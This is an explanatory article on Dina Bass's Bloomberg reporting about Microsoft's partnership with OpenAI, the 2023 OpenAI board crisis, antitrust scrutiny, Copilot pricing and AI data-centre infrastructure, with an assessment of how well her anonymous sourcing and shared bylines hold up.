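# Dina Bass's Bloomberg reporting on Microsoft, OpenAI and AI

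## Who is Dina Bass, and how does her reporting work?

Dina Bass is a technology reporter at Bloomberg News in Seattle, near Microsoft's headquarters. She covered Microsoft from 1999 until March 2025, when she moved to covering AI infrastructure, meaning the chips, servers, data centres and electricity that AI models need. According to *Dina Bass*, a speaker biography from the 2025 RAISE Summit technology conference, she was also Bloomberg's Seattle bureau chief and wrote about AI software, cloud computing and the city's start-ups. Several journalism bodies recognised her reporting on the ethical and climate questions that AI raises, and she was a finalist in 2024 for a Gerald Loeb Award, an American prize for business journalism.

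Bass's time covering Microsoft included the first five and a half years of the company's partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. She writes news stories and features, mostly about what companies have done or are about to do, often before the companies announce it. How reliable such a story is depends a good deal on its sources.

### Microsoft, Azure and OpenAI

Microsoft makes the Windows operating system and Office programs, and owns the Bing search engine, the Xbox games business and the professional network LinkedIn. Customers of Azure, its cloud-computing service, rent computing power and storage in Microsoft's data centres over the internet instead of running their own machines. Satya Nadella, chief executive since 2014, previously ran the cloud division.

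OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and carry out the range of tasks that people can. It became famous with the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Building such a model and answering questions from millions of users both take enormous amounts of computing, and OpenAI did both on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, invested again in 2021 and announced a further investment in January 2023, so it was both OpenAI's backer and its supplier. Microsoft also sold its cloud customers access to OpenAI's models.

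From 2019 to 2025 OpenAI was a capped-profit company, an unusual legal form in which investors could earn a return only up to a limit. With a hypothetical cap of ten times the investment, someone who put in $100 could take out at most $1,000. Money beyond what investors and employees were due went back to OpenAI, and a nonprofit governed the whole organization. Microsoft therefore received a profit share, a right to part of OpenAI's financial returns up to a cap, rather than ordinary shares.

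### The scoops her employer credits to her

On 6 March 2025, Sarah Frier and Jillian Ward of Bloomberg News sent colleagues a memo about Bass's new job. Roush (2025) published it on a business journalism website in *Bass to take on AI beat, Ford to cover Microsoft for Bloomberg*. Frier and Ward called Bass's career covering Microsoft "legendary". They wrote that she started during the dot-com boom and that her first interview with an executive was with Satya Nadella, then a vice president. Fifteen years later, they wrote, she broke the news that he would become chief executive. They also credited her with being first to report that Microsoft was paying $70 billion for the games publisher Activision Blizzard, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, would challenge the purchase.

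The memo is an employer's praise for a member of staff, and such memos don't list a reporter's misses. But other outlets covered all three stories as they happened, and their accounts provide a fairly good check.

The Nadella claim holds up best. On Thursday 30 January 2014, before Bloomberg's story, the technology writer Kara Swisher reported on Re/code that Nadella was the leading contender. Schwartz (2014), in *Microsoft's CEO Search Reportedly Narrowing to Inside Candidates*, wrote that some of her sources still thought the search committee might choose an outsider. Bloomberg then reported that the board was preparing to appoint Nadella. At the Reuters news agency, Damouni and Rigby (2014), in *Microsoft board close to naming Nadella as new CEO*, had their own source for much the same story and credited Bloomberg with reporting it first, on Thursday. Memmott (2014), in *Reports*, for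 the broadcaster NPR, dated Bloomberg's story to Friday, but Fox Business' *Microsoft Board to Name Nadella as CEO* also dates it to Thursday, which is probably right.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources cautioned that the plans were not final, and Microsoft declined to comment. The report also said the board was considering whether to replace Bill Gates as chairman. Microsoft (2014) announced Nadella's appointment five days later, on 4 February, and gave Gates's title as founder and board member.

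Bass deserves only part of the credit for breaking the news of Microsoft's Activision Blizzard deal. GamesIndustry.biz's *Microsoft acquires Activision Blizzard* reports that on 18 January 2022 Sarah Needleman of the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news that the two companies were close to an agreement, and six minutes later Bass added a price of nearly $70 billion. Microsoft soon published the official figure of $68.7 billion. The *Journal* reported $75 billion that day, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft to Buy Activision Blizzard for $75B, CEO Expected to Step Down*, so Bass's figure was much closer. Even six minutes can matter to Bloomberg's customers, many of whom are traders who can act on a price before a company confirms it.

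The FTC claim is the doubtful one. On 23 November 2022, Politico reported that the regulator was likely to sue, citing three people familiar with the matter. Reuters' *FTC likely to file lawsuit to block Microsoft bid for Activision* (2022) relayed the report the same day, cautioning that a lawsuit was not certain. The FTC sued on 8 December, and Bass shared the byline on Bloomberg's story about the suit, *FTC sues to stop Microsoft’s $69 billion blockbuster Activision deal* (Nylen, Bass and D'Anastasio, 2022). Frier and Ward may have meant a report between those dates that the agency had decided to sue, which is a stronger claim than that it was likely to. But they gave no date, and without one Politico has the better claim to having been first.

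### The new beat in 2025

The memo announced a reorganisation. Frier and Ward wrote that technology companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, and that Bloomberg wanted one reporter to follow that spending and any political, technical or financial obstacles to it. Bass was to cover hardware suppliers such as Broadcom, Cisco and Dell. She had already been moving toward this beat, with stories on the chips that large technology companies were designing for themselves and on the electricity that AI consumes. Brody Ford, who covered business-software companies such as Oracle and Salesforce, would also cover Microsoft, working with Matt Day.

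Bass still did some reporting on Microsoft after the memo. Fortune's *Dina Bass*, an index of her Bloomberg stories that the magazine has republished, lists a report from 12 March 2025, six days after the memo, about a broad FTC antitrust investigation of the company. She shared the byline with Leah Nylen and Josh Sisco. Her other 2025 stories in the index are on her new beat, including one in October about an agreement between OpenAI and Broadcom and another about the energy demands of AI models that reason at length before they answer. In the spring of 2026 she reported that Hut 8, a cryptocurrency-mining company, had leased out computing capacity in Texas for 15 years in a contract worth at least $9.8 billion. There is no public sign of a move since then, so she appears still to be Bloomberg's AI infrastructure reporter as of late 2026.

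### How one article is built

Bass's report on Microsoft's third investment in OpenAI shows her method well because it combines public and private information. She published it on the morning of 23 January 2023, and *Fortune* republished it. *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023) opened by stating, without attribution, that Microsoft was investing $10 billion. The fourth paragraph attributed the figure, which was spread over multiple years, to one person "familiar with the discussions", who asked for anonymity because the information was not public. In a statement Microsoft issued that day, Nadella spoke of the partnership, but the company did not give an amount.

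The rest of the article has the same mixture. Sorted by origin, its main points look like this:

| What Bass reported | Who stood behind it | What a reader could check that day |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft is making a new investment | Microsoft, in a public statement | The statement |
| The investment totals $10 billion | One unnamed person | Nothing in the statement |
| Azure remains OpenAI's only cloud provider | OpenAI, publicly | OpenAI's announcement |
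| Much of the investment takes the form of computing | Two unnamed people | Nothing public cited |
| How OpenAI's returns are to be divided | One of those two people | Nothing public cited |
| Microsoft's shares are up 0.5%, at $241.52 | No attribution | Stock-market records |

*Fortune*'s headline, "Microsoft officially throws down a $10 billion investment", is stronger than the article supports, because the investment was official but the amount was not. Editors usually write headlines, and a magazine that republishes an agency's story often writes a new one, so it would be unfair to blame Bass for the word "officially". The article's opening sentence, which is under her name, has a milder form of the same fault. News writers commonly put the most important fact first and its source lower down, once they and their editors trust the source, so the confidence of a first sentence is a poor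 guide to the evidence for it.

The article's non-public information could come from two people or three. One person "familiar with the discussions" supplied the total, and two people "familiar with the deal" described its form. The wording doesn't make clear whether the first person is one of those two.

Bass also offers her own interpretation in some passages, without citing a source. She wrote that Google, long dominant in search, "suddenly appears vulnerable", and that Microsoft wanted an inside edge over its competitors. Business reporters routinely make such judgements in passing, and these concern competition between companies more than AI itself. Bass does not appear to have talked about AI in her own voice in any substantial interview, broadcast or post.

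### What anonymity and shared bylines hide

Readers can learn little from a phrase like "a person familiar with the discussions" except that someone had access to the information. The person might work for Microsoft, for OpenAI, or for a bank or law firm that advised one of them. They may have sat in the negotiations or heard about them from a colleague. Bass explained the anonymity by saying that the information was not public, but that doesn't explain why the person talked. Their motive matters because somebody who wants a deal to look large has a reason to pass on the largest defensible number. Unlike readers, Bass and her editors presumably knew who the source was and could allow for this.

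Readers can check some of these reports by waiting. A report that a board is about to appoint someone is proved right or wrong within days, and the price of a takeover of a listed company becomes public when the companies sign. Bloomberg's two forecasts of this kind, on Nadella and on Activision's price, were right or nearly so. The OpenAI figure was harder to test because the announcement had already come out without the number, and no later event was scheduled that would settle it.

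Reports from rival outlets offer a second, weaker check. When Bloomberg reported on Nadella, Reuters found a source who said much the same. The *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* then reported that he was the preferred candidate but that the board had yet to decide, according to The Verge's news item *Bloomberg*. Such agreement is some evidence that a report is accurate, but it is weaker evidence if several newsrooms relied on the same source, which outsiders can't rule out. A handful of confirmed scoops also doesn't show how often Bass is right. Measuring that would require all of her reports from unnamed sources, including those that earned no praise.

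Shared bylines also make it hard to tell who deserves the credit or blame for a story. Of the fifteen stories of hers that Fortune lists from September 2023 to December 2025, eleven carry the name of at least one other reporter. The report of 19 November 2023 on the attempt to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive has four names on it, with Bass's last. Of the nine stories Fortune lists from March to December 2019, five are hers alone, including the first report on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Fortune's selection is a small and uneven sample of Bloomberg's output, so the later drop in solo work may mean little, but it fits a period in which the biggest stories involved several companies at once, with a reporter assigned to each.

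A joint byline does not show which reporter had the source, who wrote the text, or who only called someone for comment. The order of the names may be a clue, but the articles don't explain it. Even for the Nadella scoop, the credit is somewhat uncertain. The Verge called Bass the lead reporter on Bloomberg's article, which implies that she had help, while Frier and Ward credited her alone. Credit for a finding in a joint article belongs to Bass and her colleagues together, unless one of them has explained who found what.

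## What has she reported about the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership?

Bass covered the partnership from its first day, 22 July 2019, when the two companies announced Microsoft's $1 billion investment. From late 2023, she reported on it mostly with colleagues.

### The 2019 and 2023 investments

Bass (2019), in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI*, took the terms from the companies' joint statement. OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure, the two would develop supercomputing technology together, and Microsoft would be the preferred partner for selling what OpenAI made. The $1 billion went to OpenAI LP, OpenAI's recently created for-profit arm. *Fortune*'s headline was out of date because, as Bass noted, Musk had left OpenAI's board the year before.

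She called the deal "an about-face of sorts". Musk and other wealthy backers had founded OpenAI to build AI that could match the work of Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and now it was taking Microsoft's money. Some people in the field saw OpenAI as a counterweight to large companies that had bought up talent and used their computing power and data to pull ahead. The practical reason for the deal was that OpenAI needed funds and Microsoft had more than $100 billion in cash.

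The partnership's stated aim was AGI, and Bass quoted both chief executives on making it safe. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it was "crucial that AGI is deployed safely and securely". Nadella promised to keep AI safety "front and center". The companies added that both of their AI ethics policies would govern the work, but the article doesn't explain what either policy required. These assurances were too general for anyone to check later. Bass also reported one concrete action, OpenAI's decision in February to hold back the most powerful version of a text generator because it could write fake news.

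Microsoft was to make its $10 billion investment of January 2023 largely in the form of computing time on Azure, and two unnamed people told Bass that the previous investment had worked the same way. Computing time presumably cost Microsoft less to provide than the value it assigned to it, so investments of this kind are not equivalent to the same amount in cash.

In return, one of those people said, Microsoft would get nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered its investment, up to a fixed cap. Bass did not report the size of the cap or say whether it was equal to the investment or several times as much.

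### Why Microsoft made the deal

Bass's fullest account of the partnership's origins is *Microsoft's sudden AI dominance is scrambling Silicon Valley's power structure*, a June 2023 *Bloomberg Businessweek* feature she wrote with Max Chafkin. They interviewed Nadella, Altman and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and two other Bloomberg reporters, Davey Alba and Rachel Metz, assisted. The feature is jokier and more opinionated than Bass's news stories, and its judgements are as much Chafkin's as hers.

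Scott, who had worked at LinkedIn, got his job soon after Microsoft bought the company in 2016. At least three divisions were then doing AI research under different bosses. He added up their requests for graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, and the total was about equal to Microsoft's entire capital budget for the year, about $10 billion. He said none of the projects had a business plan. From 2019 he ran all AI research and development, and no project got AI chips without his approval.

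Microsoft had never relied on an outside company to develop a major new technology, and $1 billion was a lot for a tiny laboratory. Scott said OpenAI's use of transfer learning persuaded him. Most AI start-ups at the time trained a model for one task on data that people had labelled, such as pictures of groceries. With transfer learning, a developer trains a model broadly and then applies what it has learned to other tasks. The approach favours whoever can collect the most data and run the most chips, and OpenAI couldn't afford the chips. "Our problem is not capital," Altman said; the problem was getting the computing infrastructure built. Microsoft agreed to build OpenAI a very large computer, and got the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and the right to sell OpenAI's services to Microsoft customers. Chafkin and Bass judged that Altman gave up more control than he would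 have given a venture capital firm.

Some Microsoft engineers disliked the deal. Bill Gates, who still advised the company on technical matters after leaving its board in 2020, opposed the original investment and thought little of OpenAI's GPT models. He wanted proof that a model understood what it was saying, and suggested that passing an Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American high-school students, would impress him. In late summer 2022 Altman, Scott and others took GPT-4 to his house. It passed the exam and then answered some of Gates's own questions well. Gates then asked it to talk as if to the parents of a sick child, and later said that its empathy had particularly impressed him. Within months Microsoft was negotiating the $10 billion investment.

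Most of this comes from named people who were there, so it is better sourced than the January story. But they were also describing their own success when the deal looked brilliant, and Scott had good reason to remember his choice as a technical insight. The investor Vinod Khosla said more bluntly that Microsoft needed "some way to catch up with Google", though he had money in OpenAI himself.

Altman maintained that OpenAI was independent, but conceded that its work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. That concession is more convincing because it did not help his case. He added, "I believe they will honour their contract."

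### The board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Over the next few days, Bass worked with colleagues on several Bloomberg stories. She and Metz reported on a memo to staff from Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV's list of Bass's stories.

By Sunday afternoon, investors and OpenAI executives were trying to get Altman back. Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023), in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse*, cited unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that the directors had agreed in principle to resign but had not done so, and that Nadella was leading the negotiations. The reporters wrote that a decision to restore Altman "could come quickly", but that the talks were fluid.

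The board then appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as chief executive. Bass's next bylined story, written with Vance, Chang and colleagues, opened with the news that Microsoft had hired Altman. That was a fair account of Nadella's announcement. Nadella (2023) wrote in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, "will be joining Microsoft" to lead a research team. But on Tuesday night, two days after the announcement, Altman said he was returning to OpenAI, with Nadella's support.

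Neither story was wrong when Bloomberg published it. The Sunday report holds up well even on the points that looked least certain. Several people told the reporters that Bret Taylor, formerly of Salesforce, would join the new board, and he later became its chairman. They were unsure whether Microsoft would take a seat, and it ended up with a non-voting one. But the agreement in principle failed, and the directors seem to have abandoned it within hours.

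The hedges in a report from the middle of a negotiation deserve as much attention as the news, because the report can describe each side's position accurately and still be a poor forecast if people change their minds. Some of those involved may also talk to reporters to put pressure on the other side. Altman's supporters, for instance, would have wanted the public to hear about an agreement "in principle" to resign, though nobody outside Bloomberg knows who disclosed it. Even the plan Nadella announced on the record fell through within the week.

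### Was Microsoft a shareholder?

Three articles that Bass co-wrote in 2023 also give conflicting accounts of what Microsoft had bought. In June, Chafkin and Bass called the company OpenAI's "largest shareholder". In November, Vance and colleagues wrote that it "owns almost half of the startup". Bass and Nylen (2023), in *Microsoft says it’s not an OpenAI shareholder*, then reported a Microsoft spokesperson's statement of 8 December that the company "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and was only entitled to a share of profit distributions.

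Microsoft's description fits the profit share that Bass had reported in January. A shareholder owns part of a company, usually with votes, and the value of that part can rise without limit as the company grows. Microsoft could collect nearly half of OpenAI's returns for years without owning any of the company. "Almost half of the returns" probably became "almost half of the startup" during writing or editing. The two looser phrases were therefore errors, or at best shorthand, and Bass's earlier story had been more careful. Bass and Nylen explained the distinction well in December but did not mention that Bloomberg had blurred it.

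The distinction also suited Microsoft, because competition authorities were asking whether it had in effect taken over OpenAI, and a company that owns no shares can more easily argue that it has no control. A person familiar with the matter told Bass and Nylen that Microsoft hadn't notified the FTC because its investment in OpenAI didn't amount to control under US law. The same person said that US merger law doesn't require companies to report acquiring a nonprofit.

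But a company can have influence without shares. Bass and Nylen pointed out that the November crisis had shown both the limits and the extent of Microsoft's influence. Microsoft learned of Altman's firing only minutes before the announcement, yet Nadella then helped force the board to reverse it. Germany's competition authority found that the investment would give Microsoft a "material competitive influence", but decided against a merger review because OpenAI did little business in Germany.

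Other European authorities also left the deal alone. Bass's colleague Stolton (2024) reported for Bloomberg, in *Microsoft’s $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover*, that the European Commission had decided Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction. The British inquiry that prompted the December article ended in March 2025 without a merger investigation, according to Computing's *CMA declares Microsoft-OpenAI partnership safe from merger probe*.

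### The board observer seat

After Altman's return, Microsoft took an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which let it attend meetings but not vote. People familiar with the matter told Bass and Nylen that Microsoft executives had argued about whether to take a seat. Some feared that any seat would attract regulators, but those who wanted to watch over the investment prevailed.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. Bass (2024), in *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny*, quoted from Microsoft's letter to OpenAI, which Bloomberg had seen. She credited the *Financial Times* with reporting the departure earlier. Apple had been about to take a similar role, but an OpenAI spokesperson said the board would no longer have observers. OpenAI planned to hold regular meetings with partners and investors instead.

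In the letter, Microsoft cited the new board's progress and said its observer role was no longer "necessary". Bloomberg's headline and opening sentence linked the move to regulators, but this was Bloomberg's interpretation, and neither company confirmed it. The interpretation is reasonable, since Microsoft's executives had worried about regulators eight months earlier and American, British and European authorities were all examining the company by July.

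### The American antitrust investigation

The FTC's interest in the partnership was informal in December 2023 but became a formal investigation of Microsoft's wider business in late 2024. Bass helped report on it for more than a year.

Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) credits the first story, from 27 November, only to Bloomberg, but NDTV names the reporters as Leah Nylen, Josh Sisco and Bass. Citing unnamed people, they reported that the FTC had sent Microsoft a demand for information, hundreds of pages long, on subjects including cloud computing, software licensing, cybersecurity and AI. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, also reported the demand.

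In January 2025, the FTC published a separate staff report on partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers (FTC, 2025). Bass, Emily Birnbaum and Rachel Metz reported the agency's concern that such deals could end with the technology companies fully acquiring their AI partners.

By March, Bloomberg had seen a copy of the demand, which Nylen, Sisco and Bass (2025) described in *Trump’s FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe*. Most of the questions were about how Microsoft licenses its software, especially for use in the cloud. About a third were about AI, including what Microsoft had paid since 2016 to train models and obtain data. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was cooperating, which confirmed the investigation on the record.

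The AI questions stemmed from a suspicion that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, thereby removing a possible competitor. Jennifer Rie, an antitrust analyst at Bloomberg's research arm, had raised the same possibility in Bass and Nylen's December 2023 article.

The June 2023 feature is relevant to this suspicion, although Chafkin and Bass didn't write it with antitrust in mind. According to Scott, Microsoft had too many AI projects, which were unconnected and had no plan to make money, and he imposed order on them. The FTC was asking whether the same cuts had reduced competition. The cuts could have done both, and the timing doesn't favor either explanation, because Scott took control of AI research in 2019, the year of the first OpenAI deal. Microsoft's internal records from that year would be better evidence than Scott's recollections, and the FTC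 can demand them.

Bass was still covering the story in February 2026, almost a year after she changed beats. She, Sisco and Matt Day reported in Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) that the FTC had sent demands to companies that compete with Microsoft, at least half a dozen of them according to one person. The agency wanted evidence on whether Microsoft made Windows and Office harder to use on other companies' clouds, and on how it bundled AI and security software into those products. OpenAI had become a fairly small part of the story. The FTC had made no final decision, and the reporters noted that its investigations don't always lead to a case.

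### The restructuring

In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was discussing becoming a for-profit business and giving Altman, who had never held equity in it, a 7% stake. Reuters had already reported the plan. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that nothing was settled and that OpenAI might become a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a social purpose as well as profit. The Edge Singapore's *OpenAI discusses giving Sam Altman 7% stake in for-profit shift* reprints the Bloomberg report without reporters' names, so it isn't safe to credit it to Bass.

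Altman told staff the next day that there were no plans to give him a "giant equity stake", according to a CNBC report that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) relayed in *Fortune*. OpenAI could have discussed a stake without planning to grant one, so Bloomberg's report and Altman's denial may both have been accurate.

The main forecast, that OpenAI would seek a more ordinary corporate form, came true a year later. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) describes the plan OpenAI announced in September 2025, under which the nonprofit would control a new public benefit corporation and own at least $100 billion of its equity. Microsoft and OpenAI reached their own agreement on 28 October, and Bass's colleague Lee discussed it that day in an opinion column, *OpenAI and Microsoft Are Avoiding a Messy Breakup* (2025). Microsoft received about 27% of the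 new company, so it now owned shares, although the phrase "largest shareholder" had been wrong in 2023.

Mary Jo Foley, another longtime Microsoft reporter, explains in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026) that Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts in the October agreement, while OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Azure. Microsoft would keep exclusive access to OpenAI's models until the two companies agreed that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

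Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI may now sell all its services through any cloud provider, though its products still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft can't or won't support them. Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology until 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, and reaching AGI no longer affects the payments. These payments come from revenue, unlike the share of profits that Bass described in 2023.

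The April agreement therefore ended the Azure exclusivity that OpenAI had confirmed in January 2023. OpenAI had already signed cloud deals with Google and Amazon, so Microsoft was formally permitting what was largely happening anyway. Altman was now less worried about losing Microsoft's servers, while Microsoft had also come to depend on OpenAI, which accounted for 45% of its $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or roughly $280 billion.

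## What has she reported about Copilot, Microsoft's own models and computing?

### The supercomputer built for OpenAI

As part of the 2019 deal, Microsoft agreed to build OpenAI a supercomputer. Bass reported on 13 March 2023 that Microsoft hadn't owned anything like it and hadn't been sure Azure could run something so large without breaking. The version republished by TechCentral, a South African news site, carries only her byline and credits Max Chafkin and Ian King with helping to report the story.

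OpenAI needed a machine of that size because its models were growing. Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are numbers, until the model makes good predictions. More parameters and more text require more calculation, far more than one chip could finish in a reasonable time. Microsoft therefore linked tens of thousands of Nvidia A100s, the graphics chips that most developers then used for training. The chips work on separate parts of the calculation at the same time, but at certain points they have to exchange results before continuing. A slow connection can leave thousands of expensive chips idle, so Microsoft needed networking equipment that could carry the traffic and software that kept the chips in use.

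Because all the chips start at once, their demand for electricity rises together. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, compared this to running a microwave, a toaster and a vacuum cleaner at the same time in one kitchen. Microsoft changed how it arranged servers on their racks to prevent power cuts. The chips also give off a lot of heat, which the company removed with outside air in cool climates and evaporative coolers in hot ones.

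Answering users' questions, which engineers call inference, is easier to spread across buildings because each question needs only a small part of such a machine. Microsoft had hundreds of thousands of graphics chips for inference, in data centres across more than 60 regions. About two dozen employees, who called themselves the "pit crew", met daily to find ways of adding capacity faster. When they ran short of the trays that hold the machines' cables, they designed a new one.

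Guthrie wouldn't tell Bass what the supercomputer cost, but said "it's probably larger" than several hundred million dollars. Even several hundred million is a large fraction of the $1 billion Microsoft first invested in OpenAI.

Everyone Bass quoted in the story worked for Microsoft. The engineering details, such as a shortage of cable trays, are believable because the company had little to gain by inventing them. The claims about the machine's importance need more care. Nidhi Chappell, who managed Azure's AI infrastructure, said the system had made ChatGPT possible. Guthrie said that although it "started off as a custom thing", Microsoft had always designed it so that other customers could use the same improvements. Three months later Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Chafkin and Bass that the computer was "a real snowflake", with chips customised for OpenAI. The two accounts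 are compatible, but Guthrie was selling Azure to other companies and had a reason to stress what they could share. In its own account of the project, Microsoft said only that the machine had "thousands" of chips.

The machine now looks small compared with Microsoft's newer datacenters. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes a new generation of sites, including one in Wisconsin, that together represent tens of billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

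### What Copilot was supposed to earn

Microsoft's first paid product based on OpenAI's models was GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines of code to programmers. It had more than 10,000 corporate customers by June 2023, when Chafkin and Bass reported on plans for similar assistants in Windows and Office. Microsoft hadn't announced a price for the Office assistant. Kirk Materne, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, estimated that the Office assistant could bring in up to $48 billion a year within four years if it cost about the same as GitHub's, which started at $10 a month.

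Chafkin and Bass didn't show how Materne arrived at $48 billion, but the estimate seems to assume that every paid Office subscriber buys Copilot. They put the number of subscribers at about 400 million, and if each paid $10 a month, the total would be $48 billion a year. That was more than the roughly $45 billion Microsoft had made from all its Office programs the year before. "As much as" marks the figure as an upper limit, but readers would have had to do the multiplication to see how extreme that limit was.

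In *Microsoft will charge you $30 per month to use A.I. tools*, Bass (2023) reported on 18 July that businesses would pay $30 per user per month for Copilot on top of their existing subscriptions, which cost from $12.50 to $57. For a company on the cheapest plan, Copilot would more than triple the bill. Microsoft was still testing it with about 600 customers, including General Motors and Goodyear, and gave no date for a general release. Bass attributed the price to strong demand and to the cost of the chips and computing needed to run it. Microsoft's shares rose as much as 3.8% on the news that day, to a record.

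At $30 a month, Microsoft would need about 133 million paying Copilot users, a third of the subscribers it had in 2023, to reach $48 billion a year. Fortune (2026) reported in May that less than 4.5% of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers paid for Copilot features, or about 20 million people at most.

| Case | Paying users | Monthly price | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materne's upper estimate, June 2023 | 400 million | $10 | $48 billion |
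| The same users at the actual price | 400 million | $30 | $144 billion |
| Users needed to reach $48 billion at the actual price | 133 million | $30 | $48 billion |
| Upper limit from the May 2026 figure | 20 million | $30 | $7.3 billion |

The figure in the last row is probably too high because it ignores discounts and cheaper plans. Materne's four-year forecast runs until mid-2027, so it could still come true, but revenue would have to grow more than sixfold in about a year from May 2026. Still, $7 billion a year would be a large business for almost any other software company.

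Citi Research analysts found that some companies used only about 10% of the Copilot subscriptions they had bought, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Futurism summarised. Customers complained that the versions were confusing and didn't work well together. A Microsoft spokesperson disputed the report and said the company had never seen such a pace of growth, but gave no details. GitHub Copilot has done better, with more than 4.7 million paid subscribers by May 2026, though the start-up Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code are now strong competitors.

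In January 2023, Bass judged Google vulnerable in search. That June, she and Chafkin reported that use of Bing had risen roughly 15% after it gained a chatbot. But in March 2024, 13 months after the chatbot's launch, she reported that Microsoft had made few gains and that Google still dominated.

### Suleyman and the Inflection deal

That assessment of Bing comes from *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder* (Bass, 2024), her 19 March article on Microsoft's largest hiring of AI staff from outside. She wrote that Mustafa Suleyman would run Microsoft's consumer AI business and report directly to Nadella. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and then Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi. Most of Inflection's staff came with him, including another co-founder, Karén Simonyan, who became chief scientist of the new group.

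Bass presented the hiring as a step toward Microsoft making its own AI products outside the OpenAI partnership. She noted that Microsoft had invested $16 million in Mistral AI, a French competitor of OpenAI, the month before. Nadella told her that Microsoft was still "very committed" to OpenAI and would keep using its models. Both men described Suleyman's job as turning existing models into good products. Nadella added that post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, "may be everything" for product-makers. Suleyman admitted that Pi, which had a million daily users, had no working business model.

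The report was partly critical, although *Fortune*'s headline was celebratory. Bass wrote that DeepMind staff had complained about Suleyman's management, for which he had apologised, and that a British regulator had found that a London hospital illegally gave DeepMind 1.6 million patient records. She also noted that Reid Hoffman, another of Inflection's founders, sat on Microsoft's board, and that Bill Gates had invested in the start-up.

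Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $650 million, mostly for a licence to its software, without buying the company, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024), published two days after the announcement by US time. The fuller text in the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* cites one unnamed person for a breakdown of $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for Inflection to waive any legal rights over the mass hiring. Investors would get their money back with a modest return. The payment was half of the $1.3 billion that Inflection had raised the year before, so repaying them presumably also took some of the start-up's unspent money.

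The arrangement gave Microsoft nearly everything it would have wanted from a takeover, and some lawyers thought that it might still attract competition authorities.

Bloomberg said it was the first to report the hiring and credited The Information, a technology news site, with first reporting the financial terms. Neither version of the payment story names a reporter, so only the article on the hiring is certainly Bass's. She interviewed Suleyman on the Monday, the day before Microsoft's announcement, so Microsoft probably gave her the story in advance on the understanding that she would hold it until Tuesday. Such exclusives are useful to readers, who in this case got both executives' explanations at once, but the company chooses what to explain. Her article has no figure for what Microsoft paid.

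Fortune's index of Bass's stories includes an October 2024 article, written by her alone, reporting that Sébastien Bubeck, a Microsoft vice president for AI, was leaving to join OpenAI.

### The May 2025 feature

Two months after changing beats, Bass published another long *Businessweek* feature on Microsoft, this time with Austin Carr. Its title was *Microsoft's CEO on How AI Will Remake Every Company, Including His*, and its subheading referred to "nervous customers and a volatile partnership with OpenAI".

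The opening, which OODA Loop reprinted, is set at the World Economic Forum in January 2025. DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese start-up, had just released R1, a model about as good as OpenAI's. Computing that cost $1,000 through OpenAI cost $36 through R1, and anyone with a powerful enough computer could run R1 for free. Nadella gathered his lieutenants to plan a response. Carr and Bass concluded that his main loyalty was no longer to OpenAI, and that he wanted to sell customers whatever AI they asked for on Microsoft's platforms. By March, Microsoft had added a second DeepSeek model to its cloud at half the price of OpenAI's equivalent.

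Nadella was also developing in-house models called MAI. The next one, MAI-2, was meant to be as cheap to run as possible and would be less capable than OpenAI's best. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted much of this part of the feature in a critical commentary, *Microsoft Zoom, Zoom, Zooms to the Defensive About AI*. Nadella told Carr and Bass that Microsoft was funding OpenAI and had rights to its intellectual property, so building the same thing again "would be stupid".

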